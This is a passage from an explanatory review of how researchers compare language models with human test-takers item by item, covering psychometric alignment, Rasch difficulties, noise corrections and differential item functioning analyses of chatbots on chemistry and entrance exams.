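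GPT-5.2's results with reasoning switched on support this diagnosis. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 60% to 100% on the pendulum item, where it had made errors of physics, but only from 0% to 13% on the drone item. Item 15 is an exception, because most errors there also involved the drawing, yet accuracy rose from 7% to 90%. A model's written description also doesn't always show how it reaches an answer. Gemini 3 Flash described the drawing in item 15 wrongly in 23 of 30 runs but chose the correct answer every time.

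One failure came from the word "comoving", a technical term in another part of physics, which originally appeared in the English translation of item 1. GPT-5.2 got that version wrong in 97% of runs, though 87% of the students had answered the item correctly. After the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the model was right in 80% of runs, and they used the new version in their results.

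Tufino and colleagues conclude that students' errors come from misconceptions about physics, while the models' errors come mainly from misreading drawings and wording. They base their conclusion about the models on classifying each model's written answers, which they acknowledge is partly subjective. They also caution that the test's drawings, with their slopes and three-dimensional perspectives, may make visual errors more prominent than elsewhere.

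The items a model fails can change quickly. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and the researchers repeated the test with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a higher temperature. Average accuracy rose by only about 5 points, but accuracy on item 20 rose from 13% to 100%, while accuracy on item 4 fell from 40% to 17%. A teacher who had learned which questions the old model was likely to get wrong would have had to relearn this for the new one.

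### When the choice of items decides who is ahead

Without items 16, 17, 19 and 20, the students, not the chatbots, would lead the chemistry test, by 77% to 73%.

Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) found a reversal of this kind in a general knowledge test, reported in *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*. They gave 36 multiple-choice items in German to 316 adults and to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model they had first trained on 129 other questions in the same format. Twelve of the items came from a published test, including one about the purpose of mitosis, a form of cell division. The other 24 were new, and the researchers have not published them.

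| Items | People (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 published | 63 | 81 |
| 24 unpublished | 65 | 60 |
| All 36 | 64 | 67 |

The published and unpublished questions were about equally hard for people, but the model did 21 points worse on the unpublished ones. Wigbels and colleagues suggest that the published questions may have been in the model's training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the published questions may also cover topics that suit the model better.

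The reversal is also less certain than the reported significance tests imply, because they treat the model's score as fixed and allow only for the chance that other people would have scored differently. A different set of questions could have changed the model's score too. With 24 items, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the people's 5-point lead on the unpublished items could easily disappear with another 24 questions of the same kind.

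People's lead also doesn't extend to larger models. In another comparison, Mistral 7B answered about 88% of the 36 items correctly. Even if it got all 12 published items right, it got at least 81% of the unpublished ones right, well above the people's 65%. This result therefore doesn't support the researchers' broader claim that people still surpass models' stored knowledge on new questions.

People and models can also find different subjects hard. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks 18 Vietnamese exams by the average mark of human candidates and by the marks of several models. The candidates scored lowest on the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but the model Qwen3.5-27B got a perfect 10. The candidates did better in history, averaging 6.52, but the model ranked lowest relative to them on that exam.

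The rank correlation between the candidates' marks and the model's was 0.04, where 1 would mean that both sets of marks put the exams in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. For five closed models, which can't be downloaded, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. With only 18 exams, these results don't rule out a moderate relationship, but they show no sign of a strong one.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that models tended to do better on the kinds of question where people did worse. Across 19 kinds of question, the rank correlation between the accuracy of human raters and that of 18 models was −0.64. However, the writers designed every question to make models fail, so the questions are a poor sample of what models generally find hard. The raters also answered 315 candidate questions, while the models' results come from only the 136 left after removing those that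 fewer than three of the four raters had solved. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to mistakes by the raters rather than faulty questions.

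## Correlating item difficulty between people and models

A table of gaps on individual items, like the one for the chemistry test, shows where people and models differ, but not how closely they agree overall. He-Yueya and colleagues proposed a single number for this, psychometric alignment, which is the correlation between item difficulties calculated from people's answers and those calculated from models' answers. A value near 1 means that the items that are harder for people are also harder for models.

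The idea is older than today's chatbots. In a 2019 study that He-Yueya and colleagues describe, Lalor, Wu and Yu trained many neural networks, the type of program behind language models, on different amounts of data with some labels deliberately wrong. The resulting networks varied in ability, and the researchers used their answers to estimate the difficulty of language tasks. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) compares item statistics from people with those from early language models. The models' statistics followed people's more closely than two baselines did, except on questions about negation inside words, as in "unhappy".

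### From two response matrices to one number

The calculation needs two response matrices for the same items, one from people and one from a population of language models. The researcher fits a Rasch model to each matrix separately, so every item gets two difficulties. Psychometric alignment is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of difficulties, a measure of how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line.

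If everyone in a group has the same ability, and we set that ability to 0, the Rasch formula gives an item with facility p a difficulty of ln((1 − p)/p).

| Item | People's facility | People's difficulty | Models' facility | Models' difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | −2.20 | 95% | −2.94 |
| 2 | 70% | −0.85 | 60% | −0.41 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.00 | 80% | −1.39 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.39 | 40% | 0.41 |

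The two lists of difficulties have a correlation of 0.86, even though people find item 3 harder than item 2 and the models find it easier. Both groups find item 1 the easiest and item 4 the hardest, and this agreement outweighs the disagreement over items 2 and 3.

Parameter invariance is the reason to use Rasch difficulties. If one Rasch model described both people and language models, each item would have the same difficulty for both groups, and only chance would keep the correlation below 1. A low correlation is therefore evidence against a shared Rasch model.

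To judge whether a correlation between people and a model is low, we need to know how closely item difficulties correlate between two groups of people. He-Yueya and colleagues drew 20 further samples from each human population and correlated their item difficulties with those of the main sample. Each further sample had 150 pupils, 150 toddlers or 500 Duolingo users. The average correlation is the human ceiling. For a random floor, they generated answers by chance, with a 25% chance of being right on Eedi's four-option questions and a 50% chance on the vocabulary items.

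The random floors were 0.05 for Eedi, −0.09 for the toddlers' words and 0.07 for Duolingo, with standard deviations of 0.05 or less. These standard deviations understate the role of chance, because they come from comparing one set of random answers with many similar human samples. Across many sets of random answers to 50 items, about 95% of the correlations would fall between −0.28 and 0.28. A model population with a correlation of 0.2 may therefore be no better than guessing, even though it is well above the reported floors.

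### Simulated groups with altered items

To test how the measure responds to real differences, He-Yueya and colleagues simulated test-takers answering items of known difficulty. They created 50 items and two groups with the same spread of ability, and generated answers from the Rasch model. In some conditions, they swapped the true difficulties of some items for one group, so those items differed in difficulty between the groups. They repeated each condition 20 times.

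| Items chosen for swapping | Correlation, groups of 200 | Correlation, groups of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.86 ± 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.08 |
| All 50 | 0.37 ± 0.14 | 0.29 ± 0.15 |

The correlation falls as more items differ. But many fields would consider a correlation of 0.81 strong agreement, and in this simulation it can occur when a fifth of the items differ in difficulty between the groups. A test developer who relied on such a model population could misjudge the difficulty of 10 out of 50 questions.

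A single correlation also doesn't reliably show how many items differ. The ± figures are standard deviations across the 20 repetitions, and they are about as large as the gap between 0.87 and 0.81. If the results are roughly normally distributed, then about a quarter of the time a pair of groups with five altered items would have a lower correlation than a pair with ten.

The swaps behind the 0.37 in the last row must have left part of the original order in place, because reassigning all 50 difficulties completely at random would have given an average correlation of about zero. For two populations that have nothing in common, the expected correlation is therefore about zero, not 0.37.

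In these simulations, a difference in ability alone barely affected the correlation, but the largest gap between average abilities was one unit, the gap between 50% and 73% correct on an item of average difficulty. Strong language models are often much further ahead of school pupils than that.

### The 2024 results

He-Yueya and colleagues then applied the measure to 50 mathematics questions from Eedi, 50 words from WordBank (a database of toddlers' vocabulary), and 50 Spanish words from Duolingo.

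| | Eedi | WordBank | Duolingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random floor | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Best result with personas | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Model with the best result | Llama 8B and GPT-3.5 | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |

They first tried the mixed group of ten open models on Eedi without asking the models to imitate anyone, and the result did not come close to the human ceiling. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a similar result from Park, Park, Won and Kim in 2024, who used questions from a database course. They sorted different models into synthetic groups of higher and lower ability, and the resulting difficulties correlated at 0.35 with those from students' answers. Models of varying strength make different numbers of mistakes, but not necessarily on the questions that students find hard.

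Personas worked better, though the results depended on the prompt's wording. The simplest prompt described a pupil and asked whether that pupil could solve the problem. A longer one also asked for an explanation. The most detailed version told the model to give a plausible wrong solution if the pupil was likely to struggle. On Eedi, this version raised GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.31 with the simplest prompt to 0.58. On WordBank, it lowered Llama 8B's correlation from 0.40 to 0.26, so no single prompt was best on every test. Adding invented details to the pupil's description, such as working memory and anxiety about mathematics, did not further improve GPT-3.5's correlation on Eedi.

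Smaller models often did better than larger ones. With each model's best prompt, Llama 8B, which has 8 billion adjustable parameters, beat Llama 70B on Eedi and Duolingo and at least matched GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all three datasets. GPT-4 reached only 0.20 on Eedi, although the researchers tried just one prompt per dataset with it because of the cost. The main exception was WordBank, where Llama 70B had a clear lead. He-Yueya and colleagues suggest that personas may be less able to steer larger models towards a particular group. *Take Out Your Calculators* likewise reports that models that are weaker at mathematics often simulate struggling students better.

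The ranking of models is less certain than it looks in the table. If we treat the 50 items as a sample of possible questions, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.74. Another 50 questions could easily change the order of models with similar results.

The researchers also fine-tuned three small models, training them further on new examples. Each example contained a student's persona and some of that student's past answers. None of the students or items in the test appeared in the training data. Fine-tuning did no better than the best persona prompt on Eedi and Duolingo, but it did better on WordBank, even with data from only a few children. This may be because the WordBank training words resembled the test words. The best fine-tuned model's estimates of word difficulty were about as accurate as estimates based on 10 to 20 real children's data on the test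 words.

These models are all several generations old now. Zhou and colleagues report that some newer ones have reached rank correlations of about 0.9 on a fractions test when given detailed student profiles.

### How noise lowers the correlation

Even two human samples from the same population do not have a correlation of 1, because a limited number of answers gives only approximate difficulties. Random errors in the two lists cancel out on average when one calculates how the lists vary together, but they still add to the variation within each list. The correlation divides the first quantity by the second, so noise pulls it towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman described the effect in 1904, and the usual formula is:

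observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of list 1 × reliability of list 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated difficulties that reflects real differences between items. It can be estimated by repeating the measurement, as *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* does for yeast genes. The human ceiling also repeats the measurement, using two equally large samples from one population. Difficulties estimated from the two samples have a true correlation of 1 and the same reliability, so their observed correlation equals that reliability. The reliability is therefore about 0.93 for difficulties estimated from 150 Eedi pupils and about 0.74 for those estimated from 500 Duolingo users.

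Suppose the item difficulties for a model population have a true correlation of 0.80 with those for people, and a reliability of 0.90. The observed correlation would be 0.80 × √(0.93 × 0.90), or 0.73, on Eedi and 0.80 × √(0.74 × 0.90), or 0.65, on Duolingo. It would be lower on Duolingo only because the human difficulties are less reliable there.

Duolingo's data are noisy partly because more than 87% of the learners' responses were correct, which leaves little information about which words are hard. He-Yueya and colleagues also counted a word as known if a learner translated it correctly at least half the time, so a learner who was right on five attempts out of ten looks the same as one who was always right.

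Reliability also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. Wright (1977), in *Misunderstanding the Rasch Model*, puts the standard error of an item's difficulty at about 0.20 units for a sample of 150 on a typical test. If the items' true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.04), or 0.96. If the standard deviation is only 0.4, the reliability is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04), or 0.80. Correlations from tests with different ranges of difficulty are therefore not directly comparable, even when the samples are the same size.

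A model population's correlation with a human sample can exceed the human ceiling, because the ceiling includes the noise in both human samples, and a model population might have less noise than a human sample. A model population that gave Duolingo's true difficulties without error would have a correlation of √0.74, or 0.86, with the main human sample, compared with the ceiling of 0.74.

Noise does not explain the poor results on Eedi. If the best model population's difficulties had no noise, its true correlation would be 0.58/√0.93, or 0.60. If they were exactly as noisy as the pupils', it would be 0.58/0.93, or 0.62. On Duolingo the correction is larger, raising the correlation from 0.43 to 0.50 under the first assumption and 0.58 under the second.

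The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many people it would take to match a model population's correlation, because the error variance is inversely proportional to sample size. On Eedi, about six pupils would reach a correlation of 0.58 with the main sample. On WordBank, two or three toddlers would match the best persona result of 0.61. Duolingo has the lowest correlation of the three, 0.43, but reaching it would take the most people, almost 60 learners. These estimates are calculated from the published ceilings and are especially rough for very small samples, but they show why a correlation is hard to interpret without its ceiling.

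Difficulty estimates from models can also be noisy when the models make few mistakes. *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994) gives a rule of thumb that an item needs at least eight right and eight wrong answers before its difficulty is likely to be within one unit of a stable value. A group of 150 models that averages 95% correct produces only 7.5 wrong answers per item. At 99%, there are 1.5 wrong answers per item, and the standard error is about 0.8 units. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, reliability falls to about 0.6. Even if the items' true difficulties were exactly the same for models as for people, the correlation with the Eedi sample would then be only about √(0.93 × 0.6), or 0.75. If the models made no errors, the correlation could not be calculated.

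This may explain part of the smaller models' lead. If GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than Llama 8B while playing the same pupils, its estimates of item difficulty would be noisier and its correlation lower, even if the same questions were hard for both models. Estimating each model's reliability from a second set of runs would help distinguish this noise from a failure to imitate pupils.

But repeated runs overstate reliability for a mixed group of models. Randomly splitting 150 answer sheets from ten models into two halves puts the same ten models in each half, so the halves are likely to agree closely. Their agreement measures how much chance affects each model's answers, not how different the difficulties would have been with ten other models, which a test developer would want to know. Comparing the difficulties from five of the models with those from the other five would be more informative.

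Correcting an observed correlation for noise can produce very inaccurate estimates when reliability is low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation of psychological tasks with a true correlation of 0.80, in which the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Reporting the observed correlation alongside the human ceiling, and treating any corrected value as a rough guide, is usually safer.

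### Shifts and stretched scales

A correlation does not change if every model difficulty moves by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues gave student profiles to Mistral Small 3.2, with every combination of skills equally likely. The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.73 with those from real students but were 2.8 units too high on average. If an item that half of a group can solve became 2.8 units more difficult, about 6% of the group would solve it.

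The zero point of a Rasch scale is arbitrary, as Wright notes. If a researcher fits people and models separately and sets each group's average ability to 0, the items will appear harder for the weaker group. A correlation between the two sets of difficulty estimates ignores that shift. This is sensible when asking whether the same items are hard for people and models, but not when predicting how many pupils will pass.

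A correlation also misses differences in scale. Suppose item difficulties run from −2 to 2 for people, and each is exactly half as large for a population of models. The correlation is 1, yet among test-takers of ability 0, 12% of people and 27% of models answer the hardest item correctly. A developer using the models would underestimate how much the items differ in difficulty for people. In *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models*, Rupp concludes more generally that a correlation can be insufficient to establish invariance because it misses group-level differences.

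The root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical distance between two sets of values, reflects these differences. For Mistral Small with the same profiles, it was 3.4 units. Subtracting the average shift would still leave a typical error of about 1.9 units. In another study that Zhou and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 reached a correlation of 0.83 but had an RMSE of 1.9 units, on a test whose difficulties only ran from −2 to 2. *SMART* (2025), which simulates students to predict question difficulty, reports the RMSE together with two kinds of correlation, which is better than reporting only one of these measures.

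### Extreme items and rank correlations

A few extreme items can dominate a Pearson correlation. If four items have difficulties of −1, −1, 1 and 1 for people and −1, 1, −1 and 1 for models, the correlation is 0. Adding a fifth item with a difficulty of 5 for both groups raises it to 0.83, although people and models agree no better on the first four.

The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the items, which limits the influence of any one of them. In the same five-item example it is 0.56. Like the Pearson correlation, it is unaffected by a uniform shift or stretch, but it is also unaffected by any other change that preserves the order. Its weakness is that sampling noise can easily reverse two items of almost the same difficulty, and this counts as much as a reversal between two neighbouring items that are far apart.

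The Spearman and Pearson correlations can lead to different conclusions about the same data. Zhou and colleagues gave skill profiles to Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning, first in equal proportions and then in the proportions estimated for the real students. The Spearman correlation of the difficulties rose from 0.86 to 0.90, while the Pearson correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.72. A researcher who reported only the Pearson correlation would conclude that the information about real students had made the simulation worse. The RMSE fell from 1.3 to 0.9 units, which suggests that the simulation improved. With 15 items, neither change in correlation is large enough to show which conclusion is right.

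### Rasch difficulties or plain facilities

Fitting a Rasch model may be unnecessary if everyone answers every item. The number of right answers to an item then contains all the information about its difficulty. Items with more right answers always get a lower difficulty estimate, so the rank correlation between people and language models should be the same whether it is calculated from the difficulty estimates or the proportions of right answers.

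Zhou and colleagues calculated both versions for 24 combinations of model and instructions. In 20 of them, the Spearman correlations for facilities and difficulties agreed to within 0.01. The largest gap, 0.28, was for a reasoning model with no student profile, probably because such models tend to solve some items in every run. These items all have a facility of 100%, but the fitting program may still assign them different, very extreme difficulties.

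Using Rasch difficulties instead of facilities can change a Pearson correlation more than a Spearman correlation, because the Rasch scale spreads out the very easy and very hard items. In a group of equal ability, an increase in facility from 95% to 99% lowers difficulty by 1.65 units, while an increase from 50% to 54% lowers difficulty by only 0.16. In the earlier four-item example, the Pearson correlation is 0.86 for difficulties and 0.81 for facilities, while the Spearman correlation is 0.80 for both.

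Using plain error rates or difficulties from an item response model may make little difference in practice. *RIDE* (2025) compares 35 models' answers to mathematics problems with human ratings of the problems' difficulty. Both measures had similar correlations with the ratings. This evidence is indirect because the study used human ratings rather than people's answers.

Rasch difficulties are more useful when different people answer different questions. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on simulated young readers, defines a question's difficulty as the average success rate among those who answered it. If stronger readers received harder questions, their success would make these questions look easier than they are. A Rasch model can allow for this by estimating readers' abilities together with the questions' difficulties, as long as the groups of readers have some questions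 in common.

### Differences that one correlation can't locate

People and models can agree on which items are harder and still differ in their scores, as with the uniform models in the earlier toy example. Researchers therefore need to compare score distributions separately.

The correlation of difficulties also does not measure how well each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A common measure of this is the item-total correlation, which is high when people who solve the item tend to score high on the whole test. In *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models*, the models did no better than random answers at predicting people's item-total correlations, though they predicted other item statistics well. A test developer who chose items based on the models' answers might get the difficulty right but still include items that reveal little about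 ability.

A single correlation also doesn't show whether a few items differ greatly or many differ slightly. The simulated value of 0.81 came from changing ten of the 50 items. If the original difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, random shifts of about 0.6 units in all 50 items would produce the same value. A shift of 0.6 changes a facility of 50% to 35% or 65%. A developer could set aside the ten changed items and trust the rest, but if all 50 had shifted, every estimate would be somewhat unreliable and there would be no particular questions to remove.

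Plotting the two lists against each other can distinguish these cases. Magis and Facon's *deltaPlotR* describes software for one such method, Angoff's delta plot, which places each item by its difficulty in two groups and flags items far from the main line of points. The line accounts for any overall difference between the groups, so the method flags only relative differences in difficulty.

This can change which item stands out. In the four-item example, people and models differ most in facility on item 3, by 30 percentage points, and by only 10 points on item 2. But the models do better overall, with difficulties 0.67 units lower on average. After allowing for that, item 2 stands out more, because it is 1.11 units harder for the models than expected, while item 3 is 0.72 units easier.

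## Testing single questions at equal ability

To find out-of-line items, test developers compare equally able test-takers on each item more often than they draw a delta plot. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if members of one group are more likely to answer it correctly than equally able members of the other. Developers usually look for DIF to find items that may be unfair to a group, such as women or people taking the test in a second language. Zeinfeld and colleagues used the same analysis to compare students with chatbots.

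### Raw gaps and matched gaps

A gap in item facility does not prove differential item functioning (DIF), because one group may be stronger overall. In *Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017), men averaged 12.7 and women 11.9 on a 20-item physiology test, but three methods found no item on which men and women of equal ability differed. The researchers then simulated 1,000 men and 1,000 women with identical score distributions and two DIF items, and all three methods identified those two items.

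DIF also doesn't prove that an item is unfair. On a Czech medical school's admission test, women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. Experts attributed this to women spending more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses.

Researchers usually have to estimate ability from the test itself. Zeinfeld and colleagues matched students and chatbots on the rest score, the number of right answers on all items except the one under study. A student with 15 right answers, including item 6, has a rest score of 14 for that item. Excluding the item keeps it from influencing the measure of ability used to judge it.

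### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The oldest common method comes from medical statistics, where Mantel and Haenszel introduced it in 1959. It sorts test-takers into levels by score and counts right and wrong answers for each group at each level. Here is an invented example for one item:

| Rest score | Students right | Students wrong | Chatbots right | Chatbots wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 48 | 5 | 15 |
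| High | 16 | 4 | 40 | 20 |

Overall, 48% of the students and 56% of the chatbots are right, so the question looks easier for the chatbots. But the students do better at both levels, with 40% right compared with 25% of the chatbots among low scorers, and 80% compared with 67% among high scorers. The chatbots lead overall only because three quarters of them are high scorers, compared with a fifth of the students.

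The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the levels into one number, where N is the number of test-takers at a level:

odds ratio = sum of (students right × chatbots wrong / N) ÷ sum of (students wrong × chatbots right / N)

The top line is 32 × 15/100 + 16 × 20/80, or 8.8, and the bottom line is 48 × 5/100 + 4 × 40/80, or 4.4. The ratio is 2, so a student's odds of being right are twice those of a chatbot with a similar rest score. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF, and a ratio below 1 would mean the chatbots had the higher odds.

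Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged an item if the odds of a correct answer differed between equally able students and chatbots by a factor of at least 1.5 and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. They classed a factor of 2 or more as large. If students have a 50% chance of answering correctly on an item that favors them, equally able chatbots have a 40% chance at a factor of 1.5 and a 33% chance at a factor of 2.

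### Uniform and non-uniform differences

Logistic regression uses the rest score itself instead of a few broad levels. It predicts the log-odds of a right answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds = b0 + b1 × rest score + b2 × group + b3 × rest score × group

The group variable is 0 for students and 1 for chatbots, so the gap in log-odds between them at a given rest score is b2 + b3 × rest score. If b3 is zero, the gap is the same at every rest score, and any DIF is uniform. Otherwise the DIF is non-uniform.

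Suppose b2 is 2 and b3 is −0.2. At a rest score of 5, the gap is 1, so if students have a 50% chance of answering correctly, chatbots have a 73% chance. At a rest score of 15, the gap is −1, so chatbots have a 27% chance if students have 50%. The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss DIF of this kind because advantages at some levels cancel disadvantages at others. Non-uniform DIF can also favor the same group throughout the relevant range of ability, but by a varying amount, as Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of DIF methods.

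For each item, Zeinfeld and colleagues compared a statistical model that used only the rest score with models that added group and then the interaction between group and rest score. They flagged the item if either addition was significant at the 5% level and the two together raised McFadden's R² by at least 0.035. This measure of fit is 0 for a model that predicts no better than the item's overall proportion of correct answers and 1 for perfect prediction.

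### Results for students and chatbots

The researchers applied both methods to the 22-item chemistry test and to the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. For the exam, too, the chatbot group consisted of repeated runs of the six chatbots. The regression flagged ten items on each test:

| Test | Chatbots better at equal ability | Students better at equal ability |
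|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 12, 16, 17, 19 | 5, 6, 7, 14, 15, 22 |
| Entrance exam | 11, 13, 14, 15, 34, 40 | 16, 21, 25, 31 |

The DIF was non-uniform for three of the chemistry items and seven of the exam items. The chemistry experts discussed all ten flagged chemistry items except items 5 and 22. Nobody reviewed the content of the exam items.

The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged many more items than the regression did, 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 exam items. These include all 20 items that the regression flagged, but for each of those 20, the published Mantel-Haenszel table shows a disadvantage for chatbots where the regression shows an advantage, and vice versa.

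The Mantel-Haenszel directions for the chemistry test are also the reverse of the raw results. Students did better on all eight items labelled as chatbot advantages, and chatbots did better on all nine labelled as disadvantages. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the first mismatch as a sign that the method looks beyond raw averages. Matching can reverse a raw gap, as in the invented example, but it could hardly do so here. The chatbots got item 17 right 98% of the time. For them to be at a disadvantage, students with similar rest scores would have to do even better, yet only 48% of all students solved it. A chatbot advantage on item 6 would require fewer than about half of the comparable students to solve an item that 92% of all students solved.

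Someone probably swapped the two groups at some point in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis, which would invert every odds ratio. The regression's directions are therefore the ones to use. They agree with the raw results on all ten flagged chemistry items. The paper gives no raw results by item for the entrance exam, so the evidence there is indirect. The two tables disagree in the same systematic way as they do for chemistry.

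The lists have other gaps. The text includes chemistry item 1 among the items the regression flagged, but the table of regression results omits it. Neither method's list includes item 20, although every chatbot answer to it was right, compared with 55% of the students' answers. When one group makes no mistakes, its estimated log-odds are infinite, which may be why item 20 is missing. An item's absence from the lists is therefore not good evidence that it is equally hard for students and chatbots.

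### Placebo runs with people in place of chatbots

To see how often the methods wrongly flag items, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Both groups now came from the same population, so any flagged item was a false alarm.

| False alarms in 50 runs | Chemistry | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | 28 of 1,100 tests (2.5%) | 67 of 2,000 tests (3.4%) |
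| Regression | 31 to 40 of 1,100 tests (2.8% to 3.6%) | None of 2,000 tests |

These totals are sums of the published counts for single items, some of which the paper gives only as a range. The overall false-alarm rates are below the 5% allowed by a test at the 5% level. Zeinfeld and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Mantel-Haenszel has a high false-positive rate, because several items were flagged in 8% to 10% of runs. Some items will exceed the average by chance. At a rate of 3.4%, about one exam item in 40 should reach five or more false alarms in 50 runs, and two did.

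The regression did clearly better on the entrance exam, but not on the chemistry test, where its false alarms were concentrated in items 5, 9 and 10, with 8 to 11 each. Among the students, these items had very low item-total correlations (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04), so solving them was only weakly related to how well a student did on the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using the regression only on items with an item-total correlation of at least 0.20, a common minimum in test design. This rule removes item 5 from the chemistry results.

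The rule is sensible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing which items caused trouble, and they could not test it on the exam because the regression had no false alarms there. The underlying problem may be that these items were too easy. In the placebo runs, the regression flagged six chemistry items more than once, items 5 to 10, which are the only six that more than 90% of students solved. McFadden's R² measures improvement in fit relative to how uncertain the answers were to begin with. An item that 95% of people answer correctly needs less than a third as much improvement to reach 0.035 as an item that 50% answer correctly, so a few chance mistakes can be enough.

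Excluding easy items can remove questions that nearly all students can answer but chatbots often miss. These questions show some of the most informative differences between people and models, so collecting more data on them would be better than discarding them.

The same threshold can also be too strict for items of medium difficulty. The regression did not flag chemistry item 3, even though the chatbots led by 31 percentage points on it. So the regression flagged fewer items partly because it requires a larger difference. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) proposes unified thresholds to make results from different methods easier to compare.

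Placebo runs also can't reveal errors that arise when one group is stronger, because the placebo group and the remaining people have the same average ability. In the simulations of *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025), one group was half a unit more able and no item had DIF, but the false-alarm rate was about 10% to 15% instead of 5%.

This problem can affect the rest score. Under a Rasch model, people with equal total scores have equal chances on each item, but only if the total includes the item under study. A rest score is a noisy measure of ability, so among people with the same rest score, those from the stronger group will tend to be slightly more able and do slightly better on the item. A more demanding placebo test would compare a stronger group of students with a weaker one.

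### Why an advantage on one item creates a disadvantage on another

Suppose people and chatbots take a test of ten equally hard items. The chatbots have memorised the answers to two items and are otherwise just like the people. A person who gets six items right has, on average, a 60% chance on each item. A chatbot that gets six right got two from memory and four of the other eight, so its average on those eight is 50%. Compared with people who have the same total score, the chatbots appear to be 40 points better on the memorised items and 10 points worse on the other eight, although they have no weakness on those eight.

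The gaps cancel exactly (2 × 40 − 8 × 10 = 0), as they always do when two groups have the same total score. Both groups have the same number of right answers per person, so if one does better on some items, it must do worse on others. A rest score leaves out the item under study, so the gaps cancel only approximately. The problem remains, though, because leaving out that item does not remove DIF from the other items, as Wallin and Huang point out.

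In the chemistry results, item 17 is much easier for chatbots than item 6, relative to how students do on the two items, wherever one sets the zero point. The results do not show whether this is because chatbots are unusually good at applying rules, unusually bad at reading diagrams, or both.

Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the newer chatbots may have seen the questions in training, which could produce false signs of an advantage. Because the test compares people and chatbots at equal overall ability, memorising some questions could also produce false signs of a disadvantage on questions the chatbots had not seen.

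### Anchor items

One remedy is to match test-takers only on anchor items, which the researcher assumes are equally difficult for both groups at equal ability. The result depends on choosing the right anchors. In Wallin and Huang's example of five Rasch items, one group has advantages of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 units over a comparison group of equal ability. If a researcher wrongly uses the fifth item as the anchor, the advantages become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and that group's estimated ability rises by 0.8. Three items that had no DIF now seem to put that group at a disadvantage. Both descriptions predict exactly the same answers, so even unlimited data could not show which is correct.

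Zeileis (2024), in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, analysed a 13-item mathematics exam that 729 students took in two sessions, with partly different questions. When item 1 was the anchor, almost every other item seemed to differ in difficulty between the sessions, but when item 10 was the anchor, only items 1, 7 and 9 differed substantially. Zeileis preferred item 10 because students in both sessions had to solve the same kind of system of three equations, with only the numbers changed. Using a procedure to choose the anchor from the data gave item 12 and led to much the same conclusion.

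Such an argument is harder to make for people and chatbots. Even with identical wording, a question can be easier for a chatbot because it was in the training data, or harder because the chatbot misreads a drawing. Choosing anchors from the data requires other assumptions. Some methods start with all items and repeatedly remove those that show DIF. Others set the zero point to minimize the sum of the absolute differences, which in a Rasch model means using the median difference. In Wallin and Huang's example, the median gives the right answer because three of the five items have no DIF.

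These methods become unreliable when DIF is widespread, particularly if most of it favours one group. DIF may well be widespread between students and chatbots, since the regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items even with its strict threshold. A researcher can at least repeat the analysis with several plausible sets of anchors and report which items are flagged each time.

No choice of anchors helps if every item on the test favours the same group. Briggs, in a course chapter also called *Differential Item Functioning*, notes that in that case matching within the test can't separate bias from a real difference in ability. Separating them requires an outside measure of ability that means the same thing for people and chatbots.

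### When equal scores reflect different skills

All of these methods assume that one ability explains both groups' results. Suppose a test has ten text items and ten diagram items. A student with 14 right answers may have solved seven of each, while a chatbot with 14 solved all ten text items and four diagram items. Matching treats them as equally able and finds DIF of 30 percentage points on all 20 items. These differences arise because the two test-takers have different skills, not because any single item is peculiar, and a model with separate abilities for text and diagrams could describe both.

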